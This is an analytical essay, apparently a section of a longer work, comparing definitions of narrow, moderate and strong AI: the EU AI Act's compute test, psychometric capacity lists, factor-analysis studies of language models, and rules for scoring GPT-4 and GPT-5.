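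- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery:** it operates successfully in domains that need different cognitive abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- **G.4, majority task domain mastery:** it operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains.
- **G.5, fully general:** it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks in all domains.

G.1 and G.2 together correspond to narrow AI. G.3 is the closest match to moderate AI in any of these schemes. G.4 is roughly strong AI if operating "successfully" means doing about as well as people do, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify.

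They put AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Claude reasoned better, could operate a computer and scored higher on their other three scales, which cover autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of goals. G.3 is evidently wide enough that a model can improve a great deal without leaving it. To reach G.4, a model must cover a majority of domains, and whether it does again depends on how the tester divides them up.

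### General-purpose AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act needs to set a minimum level of generality because companies have legal duties if their models are general enough. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition is reasonable, but a company can't check its model against it because it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model must do them.

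The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because the Commission thinks it isn't feasible to list the tasks that a general model must be able to do. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold comes from recital 98 of the Act's preamble, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and have learned from a large amount of data. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10^23 operations.

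Compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, not what the model can do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

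The European Commission raised the threshold while writing the guidelines. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the draft set it at 10^22, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included several smaller models that academics and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, and that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason for a regulator to raise the threshold, but it has nothing to do with how many tasks those models could perform. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the range of the final examples as 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, so at least one still falls below the threshold.

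The Act's category of general-purpose AI covers everything broader than narrow AI, so it can't separate moderate from strong AI. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider further duties, but still classes the model as general-purpose. Strong AI would be general-purpose AI too.

### Four systems in five schemes

The table applies the definitions to a chess engine, AlphaFold, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and a frontier model of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aguirre classifies chess programs and AlphaFold, and the Commission discusses a chess-playing model. The other entries are inferences from the definitions. The table omits Marr's scheme because applying it would require knowing what each developer wanted.

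| Scheme | Chess engine | AlphaFold | GPT-2 | Frontier model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Narrow | Narrow | No clear place | Moderate or strong |
| Kilian and colleagues | Below moderate | Below moderate | Below moderate | At least moderate |
| Aguirre | Narrow | Narrow | General-purpose, below weak AGI | At least weak AGI |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.1 | G.1 | No clear place | G.3 or G.4 |
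| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | Disputable | General-purpose |

The schemes agree about the chess engine and AlphaFold, but GPT-2 is harder to classify because it was broad and bad at nearly everything. It could continue a text on almost any subject and could translate or summarise to some extent, but few people would have called it competent at either. It fits Aguirre's general-purpose category because it did things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. It has no obvious place on the scale from G.1 to G.5, since the lower levels require mastery of something and G.3 requires success in several domains. The working definition of moderate AI has the same gap, because it also requires competence. Morris and colleagues instead rate performance separately from generality.

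Under the AI Act, the size and compute tests give different results for GPT-2. With 1.5 billion parameters, it passes the size test in recital 98, but it falls far below the compute threshold of 10^23 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model of GPT-2's size would have to process about 11 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. GPT-2's training text was about 40 gigabytes, or very roughly 10 billion tokens, so OpenAI would have had to run through all of it about a thousand times. One could reconcile the two tests by saying that 40 gigabytes no longer counts as "a large amount of data", but then the lower edge of the category would rise as the industry's training sets grow.

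Even a highly competent system can be hard to classify as narrow or moderate. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess, Go and many video games. Aguirre lists it as general-purpose AI, alongside language models such as GPT-4. The European Commission does not count a model that can only play chess or video games as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, MuZero seems to fit best at G.2, since their example for that level is a system that masters board games. The disagreement is about whether playing many different games counts as doing many kinds of task or only one.

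The schemes differ on where the middle category ends, which affects how they classify the frontier model. It may already count as strong AI if that requires only most human capacities or a majority of task domains. It is not yet strong if the requirement is every domain, as in the survey, or expert performance at nearly everything, as in Aguirre's full AGI.

### How long will the middle last?

Some people, including Aguirre, regard moderate AI as a brief stage on the way to strong AI. He lists capacities in which the general-purpose systems of 2024 lagged behind human experts. For each one, he estimates the probability that human-level performance will come from scaling up current methods, from combining them with other known techniques, or from something new. For planning, he gives 10% to scaling, 85% to known techniques and 5% to new ones. For originality, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%.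 Sentience is the only capacity for which he thinks a new technique is the most likely route. He concludes that AI is on track to exceed human intelligence broadly without a fundamental discovery. Progress should also speed up because companies are spending several times what the Apollo programme cost and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

How strongly his estimates support this conclusion depends on how many of the capacities a system needs. Thirteen of them are considered here, excluding sentience, which strong AI does not require, and memory, which is discussed below. His chances that a new technique will be necessary range from 5% for reasoning to 30% for maintaining a model of the world. These chances add up to 1.65, so on average fewer than two of the thirteen would need a new technique. This supports the expectation that *most* human capacities will arrive by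 known methods.

It is much less certain that known techniques will be enough for *all* thirteen. If the thirteen were independent, the chance that none would need a new technique would be only about 16%. Aguirre says they are not independent, because progress in one usually goes with progress in others, so the chance implied by his estimates should be higher. But it can't exceed 70%, since world models alone have a 30% chance of needing something new. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI will reach the working definition of strong AI much better than the claim that it will reach his own full AGI. It also leaves the timing open. Aguirre gives known techniques an 85% chance of producing human-level physical skill, but engineers still have to build the robots and make them reliable.

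If the middle period began with ChatGPT-3.5 in late 2022, it has lasted about four years so far, whereas nearly all AI was narrow for more than half a century before that.

The case for a long middle starts from jagged profiles, in which a system is far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Making such a model better at mathematics would not improve its memory. Aguirre himself expects AI to be well beyond humans in some respects and well below them in others, because abilities that go together in people need not do so in machines.

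A single weak capacity can also spoil many tasks. Aguirre points out that if a job has twenty steps and every one has to be right, a worker must be about 97% reliable at each step to have an even chance of finishing it. At 90%, the chance falls to about 12%. A model could therefore know more than any human about every step and still be a poor substitute for an ordinary employee. Such a weakness affects schemes that count tasks, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, more than lists of capacities, where it counts only once.

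Jaggedness alone doesn't keep a system between narrow and strong AI, though. It does so only if the gaps persist and the definition of strong AI excludes systems with a few gaps. A system with a very poor memory could still have most human capacities if it did well enough elsewhere, which would make it both strong and jagged. But it could never reach G.5, or match humans in all domains as the survey's AGI must. A jagged profile is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait for complete generality, but a rather weak reason to expect one for strong AI as defined by "most".

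Moderate AI could also last because people decide not to go further. Aguirre wants them to make that choice because he thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He proposes that governments cap the computation available to AI and encourage "tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks the full combination. If governments did so, moderate AI might last for decades even if engineers knew how to go further.

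### Do many narrow systems make a moderate one?

Suppose a company puts a chess engine, a translation program, a tax calculator and twenty other narrow programs behind one chat window, with a simple rule that sends each request to the right program. If we simply count the kinds of task it covers, the product is moderate AI. If we sort AI by what it can do and ignore the technique, it seems unfair to object that the product is really 23 separate programs.

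People have still classified products somewhat like this as narrow. Before their makers rebuilt them around language models, Siri and Alexa could set a timer, play a song or report the weather, largely by passing each request to a separate function. Aguirre lists both as narrow AI, Chassang and colleagues list them as weak AI, and Morris and colleagues put them in their narrow column.

The survey of scenarios is less clear. *Definitions for Conditions*, another version of its list, includes a condition called "high narrow", in which AI reaches or exceeds human level at most tasks, but through a mix of agents and services that each work in one domain. The corresponding condition in the published study is called "AI ecology" and doesn't use the word "narrow". Both lists place it after "moderate". A large enough collection of specialised systems could apparently count as both narrow and more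 advanced than moderate AI.

A fair way to decide is to give the product tasks that none of its programs can complete alone. For example, a user might receive a letter in Polish about a tax bill and want to know whether the amount is right and how to reply. The translator can translate the letter and the calculator can do the sum, but something still has to pick out the relevant figures, notice which tax year they belong to, and work out what the reply should ask for. The 23 programs form 253 possible pairs, and testing each program alone doesn't show how well any pair works together. A tester could also ask for something that none of the 23 was built to do.

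If the product fails such tests, it is a collection of narrow systems, and the tester can tell this without looking inside it. If it passes, whatever connects the parts must have broad ability of its own, and the product should count as moderate. Many current AI products have this structure. Aguirre describes them as composites, in which one neural network supplies the core cognitive ability while other networks and tools handle narrower jobs. Handing a chess position to a chess engine doesn't make a chatbot narrow.

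The distinction matters to anyone who has to predict what the product will do with an unexpected request, but hardly matters to someone who only wants the 23 listed services.

European law gives a different answer because the definition in Article 3(63) applies to models, not to the products that contain them. A company could build a single assistant from several of the European Commission's examples of narrow models, such as those that transcribe speech, sharpen images and predict the weather. None of these would become a general-purpose AI model, even if the public saw only one system that did all three jobs.

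## What counts as a human cognitive capacity?

To decide whether a system has most human cognitive capacities, we need a list of them, and everyday language is a poor guide. We use the word "memory" both for holding a phone number in mind and for recalling a wedding ten years ago, but the two may depend on different abilities. Psychologists have a better method, which is to give many people many different tests and see which scores rise and fall together.

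### Factor analysis and CHC theory

Suppose 1,000 adults take four tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension are verbal tests. Mental rotation (judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles) and paper folding (working out where the holes in a folded and punched sheet will be after it is unfolded) are spatial tests. The table gives invented correlations between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so.

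| | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **Reading** | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **Rotation** | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| **Folding** | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

People who do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, but the tendency is stronger within each pair. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce such a table. Two are enough here, and a psychologist would probably name them verbal and spatial ability. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If every test has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor, tests in the same pair should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do. If the two factors correlate with each other at 0.5, tests from different pairs should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, which also matches the table. The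 factors leave 36% of the variation in each test unexplained (1 − 0.64). This part comes from luck and from whatever is peculiar to the test, such as which words it included.

A general factor above the two factors would explain the correlation of about 0.5 between them if each had a loading of about 0.71 on it, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The resulting model has three layers, with specific skills at the bottom, two broad abilities in the middle and one general factor at the top.

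Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory has the same three layers but many more entries. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces it to John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, which built on earlier work by Raymond Cattell. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The narrow abilities at the bottom include induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major clinical intelligence tests followed CHC designs, openly or not, by the 2000s.

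The broad abilities change differently with age, which is further evidence that they are distinct. Studies reviewed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) suggest that processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19. Fluid reasoning also peaks and declines fairly early, while crystallised knowledge peaks later and lasts longer.

The general factor is more controversial. In human test results, a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation (57% in the invented example), and Krakauer reports that the versions of *g* from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. Nobody seriously disputes this pattern, but psychologists disagree about whether one underlying capacity causes it. Each test might instead draw on a large pool of small mental processes, with any two tests sharing some of them.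 Or abilities might help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words. A list of capacities can use the middle layer without settling this question.

A more serious limitation for assessing machines is that factor analysis detects only abilities in which people differ. If all 1,000 adults know that a toy still exists when a cloth covers it, they all get the same score, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. The method would therefore miss this knowledge, which a machine might lack.

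### Two lists made for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten abilities on CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research for their ten "faculties", including experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that healthy people's scores might hide. For example, Burnell and colleagues cite research that found people with amnesia could still learn and retain a skill, which suggests that learning how to do something is separate from learning facts.

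Eight of their faculties are basic. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic ones. The table matches the two lists approximately, based on the narrower abilities under each heading.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception; generation |
| Mathematical ability | Reasoning; problem solving |
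| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; executive functions; problem solving; social cognition |
| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation |
| Speed | Not a faculty, but measured alongside all of them |
| No separate entry | Attention |
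| No separate entry | Metacognition |
| Divided among several abilities | Social cognition |

"Generation" means producing outputs such as speech, text or movements. "Executive functions" are abilities, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response, that keep behaviour directed at a goal.

Hendrycks and colleagues include ten kinds of speed in their list, from reading speed to reaction time. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, but they leave it off their list because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Leaving it off seems the better choice. If a company moved a model to faster chips, the model would answer sooner, but it would be odd to say that the model had gained a new cognitive capacity.

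Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. A student uses it to judge which exam answers are probably wrong, or to decide when they know a chapter well enough to stop revising it. The closest item in the Hendrycks list is a test of whether a model avoids making up facts. But a model could do better on this test by knowing more facts, without having the metacognitive ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

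Attention includes concentrating for a long time, ignoring distractions and noticing something unexpected. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it in their definitions of reasoning and working memory but don't list it separately. They also divide social ability among other capacities, placing working out what other people believe under reasoning, recognising an emotion in a face under visual processing, and some kinds of empathy under common sense. Burnell and colleagues group social abilities together and add cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, acknowledging that the last two could be harmful. Including deception doesn't mean that a system ought to deceive people, because the list covers what a system can do. They treat what it tends to do as a separate subject.

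How a list groups capacities affects how much a weakness counts. Working memory is one of ten abilities in the first list, but in the second it is one of six executive functions that together make up a single faculty. A system with very poor working memory could therefore be credited with a different number of capacities depending on which list is used.

### The body, creativity, emotion and consciousness

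Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues include motor control, the ability to "control a body or robotic actuators", under generation. They mention touch, smell and temperature perception but don't develop them, since it is unclear how important these are for intelligent behaviour.

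CHC theory has not settled which capacities count. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also uses the theory to grade the generality of AI systems, but it includes a sensory and motor domain and concludes that a system without these abilities lacks the full human range.

A person who is paralysed from the neck down can still reason, plan and remember, which is a good argument for leaving movement out of the definition. But such paralysis cuts the brain off from the muscles. To catch a ball, the brain normally has to predict where it will land and correct the hand as it moves, and it isn't obvious why this should count as less cognitive than recognising the ball. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) criticises a definition of AGI for apparently leaving out physical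 tasks such as locomotion. It also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. Leaving out movement therefore removes an area in which machines have traditionally been weak. This makes a large difference to a definition that requires every human capacity, but less to one that requires most.

Neither list has a heading for creativity. Burnell and colleagues explain that people often define a creative product as both new and good, but that judgements of quality are subjective, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. They instead include some of the ingredients of creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking and forming scientific hypotheses. Hendrycks and colleagues test the flow of ideas under memory retrieval, for example by asking for as many uses for a pencil as possible, though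 a person could list many dull uses without being creative in the usual sense.

Both lists include recognising emotion in other people, and Burnell and colleagues also include expressing it through tone of voice. Neither list requires a system to feel anything.

Neither list includes consciousness, though Burnell and colleagues come close with "thought generation", the ability to produce internal thoughts in words, images or some more abstract form. They say that conscious thought is critical for human problem solving, but that a system's thoughts may be impossible to evaluate. Goldfeder and colleagues consider adding subjective experience to their classification of AGI definitions, but decide against it because they know of no test that could disprove a claim that a system has it.

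One way to study language models is to ask them about themselves. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the scores, although the questionnaires covered many subjects. It partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about subjective states and bodily experiences. A high score on an anxiety questionnaire might therefore show only that a model tends to talk as if it had an inner life.

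### Do machine abilities divide in the same way?

CHC theory describes differences between people, so its groupings may not hold for machines. Researchers can check whether they do by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) makes this comparison but stresses that it is mathematical, not cognitive.

So far, the human groupings have not shown up clearly in models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies. In 2023, Burnell and other colleagues fitted three factors to the scores of 29 models, but the fit fell short of the usual standard in social science, as they had expected with so few models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist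 knowledge. Krakauer adds that they used 591 models and concluded that the scores reflected achievement, much like crystallised knowledge in people, with little evidence of fluid intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

These percentages are higher than the 40 to 60% typical of people, but that doesn't necessarily mean general intelligence is even more important in machines. If we tested children aged 4 to 16 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. Similarly, Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, and that models also share much of their training data.

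Krakauer's own figures are weak evidence that the abilities have begun to vary more independently of one another. On four benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when companies were releasing models that specialised in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges.

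In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, though many were modified versions of the same few originals. They compared six possible structures and favoured one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. All six structures either grouped the questions by benchmark or put them all together, so the comparison could not have detected a memory factor that ran through several benchmarks. The result therefore doesn't show whether machines have distinct capacities for, say, memory and reasoning.

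Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the human groupings more directly in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, with the tasks sorted into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for events), social reasoning and metacognition. If these groups also apply to models, a model's scores on all but one of the tasks in a group should help predict its score on the remaining task, even after accounting for the model's general ability.

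They helped very little. The prediction error fell by 3%, with enough uncertainty that the true improvement could be zero. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and the psychologists' grouping beat only about 85% of them. The method was probably sensitive enough to detect groups about as distinct as those in human data, since the correct grouping beat at least 95% of the alternatives in 97 of 100 simulations with such groups.

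But the results don't show that the grouping works for people and fails for machines. Hou and colleagues could compare people and models directly on five tasks that 345 people had taken. Scores on the two working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 among the people and 0.08 among the models, but the overall difference in how strongly the tasks grouped was within the margin of error. The study included only models with publicly downloadable weights, none larger than 141 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems might differ.

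The evidence on model size supports the comparison with children's ages up to a point. The general factor, the main dimension in the models' scores, correlated at 0.80 with a measure of model size. Adjusting for size reduced the factor's share of the variation from 39% to 27%, so size explains some of the factor but not all.

One of the tasks shows that what looks like a single human ability can be two separate ones. In a digit-span test, someone repeats a string of digits either forwards or backwards. The models repeated nine digits forwards correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. With three digits backwards, the models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%. A person who can repeat nine digits would be expected to reverse three easily. The test measures memory in people, but it measures something else in these models, because the digits stayed in view and repeating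 them forwards was only copying.

A list of human capacities is still useful for classifying AI, because the working definition of strong AI is about performance and doesn't require a machine's abilities to form the same groups. But someone who does well on a few working-memory tests will probably do well on others, and testers can't assume the same of a machine, so it is safer to check its narrow abilities one by one.

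Saying that a system has a capacity such as working memory should mean only that it can do what people do with that capacity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) warns against the "ascription fallacy", the assumption that a machine with human-like results must produce them in a human-like way. Its main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments, which predicts people's choices well. On one of these tasks, other language models that were given only information about how the task worked sometimes matched human behaviour about as closely as Centaur did.

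### Capacities that only machines have

A list of human capacities leaves out anything humans can't do. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images, and they expect AI systems to develop other abilities that don't fit their list. This is not a defect when sorting systems by how much of human cognition they cover, just as echolocation doesn't bring a bat any closer to having a human mind. But predicting everything an AI system might do would require a second list that covers nonhuman abilities.

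It isn't always clear whether an ability counts as a human cognitive capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues include generating images and short videos in visual processing, and one of their sample tasks is to generate a video of somebody typing on a keyboard. Most well-educated adults could imagine this scene but could not produce the video without equipment, so they would fail part of a test meant to describe their abilities.

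Reading is also a borderline case. People take in text through sight or touch, but a language model receives it directly as tokens, which partly explains why these models have had trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues include this kind of text perception even though humans don't have it. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

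### Is human intelligence general?

Some researchers object to using human beings as the model of general intelligence. The best known is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" and said that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”* quotes him as saying on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possibilities.

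Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed what was remarkable about chess, which is that people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

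Goldfeder and colleagues reject the charge of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, which covers every computable environment, and take general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. In their view, humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that plays much better isn't particularly hard to write.

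Hassabis's point about Turing machines is weak. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The invention of chess and aeroplanes is much better evidence of general intelligence, because evolution can't have prepared people for either. Humans can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but almost none of the others would ever matter to anyone. Human intelligence is therefore narrow compared with everything computable, but only the comparison with a chess engine matters for strong AI, and by that standard human intelligence is broad.

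Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that they are arguing about a word. They answer that the wrong word can mislead a whole field into imitating humans, a goal they consider far too limited. This is a reasonable objection to making strong AI the final aim of research, but we can still use the category to describe systems.

They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform humans at any human task and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, and they reject checklists of abilities because there is no end to the skills one could test. However, they don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, so anyone measuring a system's speed of learning still has to choose what it should learn.

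## How many capacities are "most", and at whose level?

Two people could accept the working definition of strong AI, agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system has "most" human cognitive capacities at "about human level". One might count the capacities that reach human level, while the other averages performance across all of them. They might also disagree about whether "human level" means the level of an ordinary adult or a professor.

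### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities a maximum of 10 points, so that the total is a percentage. They marked two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
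| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory. It earned both points for text, neither of the two for sound, one of the four for images and video, and one of the two for combining different kinds of information. It could do what an educated adult does with written information but very little of what the same adult does with sights and sounds, so the score doesn't mean that its memory was 40% as good as a person's.

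Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If each weight could be anything from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total score could fall anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%. But no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on all ten abilities.

Published scores for individual models seem to stop at GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the paper's scores that November. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that uses the definition to track the progress of the industry as a whole. Scoring a new model takes some work because the definition is a list of tasks, and people have to judge whether the model can do each one. Hendrycks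 and colleagues expect different judges to reach different totals.

Todd guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that the later GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100%. Because GPT-5 was released in August 2025, its 57% score is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026, though it is a good example for comparing scoring rules.

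### From "most" to "all"

The simplest way to apply the word "most" is to choose a pass mark and count the capacities that reach it.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Abilities with at least 9 points | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Abilities with at least 5 points | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Abilities with at least 4 points | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average | 27% | 57% |
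| Weakest ability | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 5 points out of 10, GPT-5 has exactly half of the abilities. Lowering the mark to 4 gives it a large majority, enough to call it strong, because three of its scores are exactly 4. But 4 points is hardly "about human level", and with a stricter mark of 9 it has only three abilities. GPT-5 therefore falls well short of the working definition of strong AI, even though its average is above 50%.

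"Most" also leaves open which capacities a system may lack. If it means at least six of ten, 386 different sets of capacities qualify. A system could then count as strong AI without reasoning, working memory or either kind of long-term memory, which would be very strange. "All" allows only one set, so it is much easier to apply.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose "all" for AGI, which in their scheme means a score of 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets their definition the same way, as requiring a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile. On this reading, GPT-5 would fail whatever its total score, because its profile is jagged.

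A requirement of 100% may be stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase to mean a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a college degree. The list includes calculus, art history, keeping a musical beat and judging which of two notes is higher. Many graduates would lose points somewhere on it, so a system could match a typical graduate and still not be an AGI.

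In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) forecast the arrival of AGI using a slightly lower threshold, a score above 95%. (Khoja also co-wrote the original paper.) This allows for a few small failures, but a system that completely lacks one ability can't reach it, since its maximum is 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

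This system would still be strong AI under the working definition. Someone who finds that absurd probably wants a definition that says "all" instead of "most", or a short list of capacities that every strong system must have.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

An average lets a high score cancel a low one. With the weakest-link rule, the lowest score decides everything. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the two rules with a formula called the generalised mean:

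AGI_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

- n is the number of capacities, and s_i is the system's score in capacity i.
- p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The lower it is, the more a weak score counts.

Suppose a system has only two capacities, with scores of 90 and 10. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. When p is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, 30. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, 18. As p falls further, the result approaches the weaker score, 10. A system with scores of 50 and 50 would get 50 at every value of p, because lowering p only penalises uneven scores.

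Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1 rather than choosing a single value. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, down from ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5). A system with full marks in nine capacities and zero in the tenth would get about 38%.

These figures are less objective than they look, because GPT-5's zero for memory storage requires an arbitrary choice. Any zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39%, and one billionth about 8%. Nobody can measure whether a model's memory is a hundredth or a billionth as good as a person's, yet the choice changes the result far more than most real improvements would.

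Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for the formula, because the test's designers chose how hard to make the puzzles, and the same model would have scored higher on easier ones.

The better argument for penalising weaknesses is that a single task may need several capacities. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time when it uses any one of nine capacities, but only 10% of the time when it uses the tenth. If each task uses one capacity, and all ten are needed equally often, the system will complete 82% of its tasks, which is its average score. If every task needs all ten and failures are independent, it will complete only about 4%. Even the weakest-link rule, which gives 10%, is too generous in that case.

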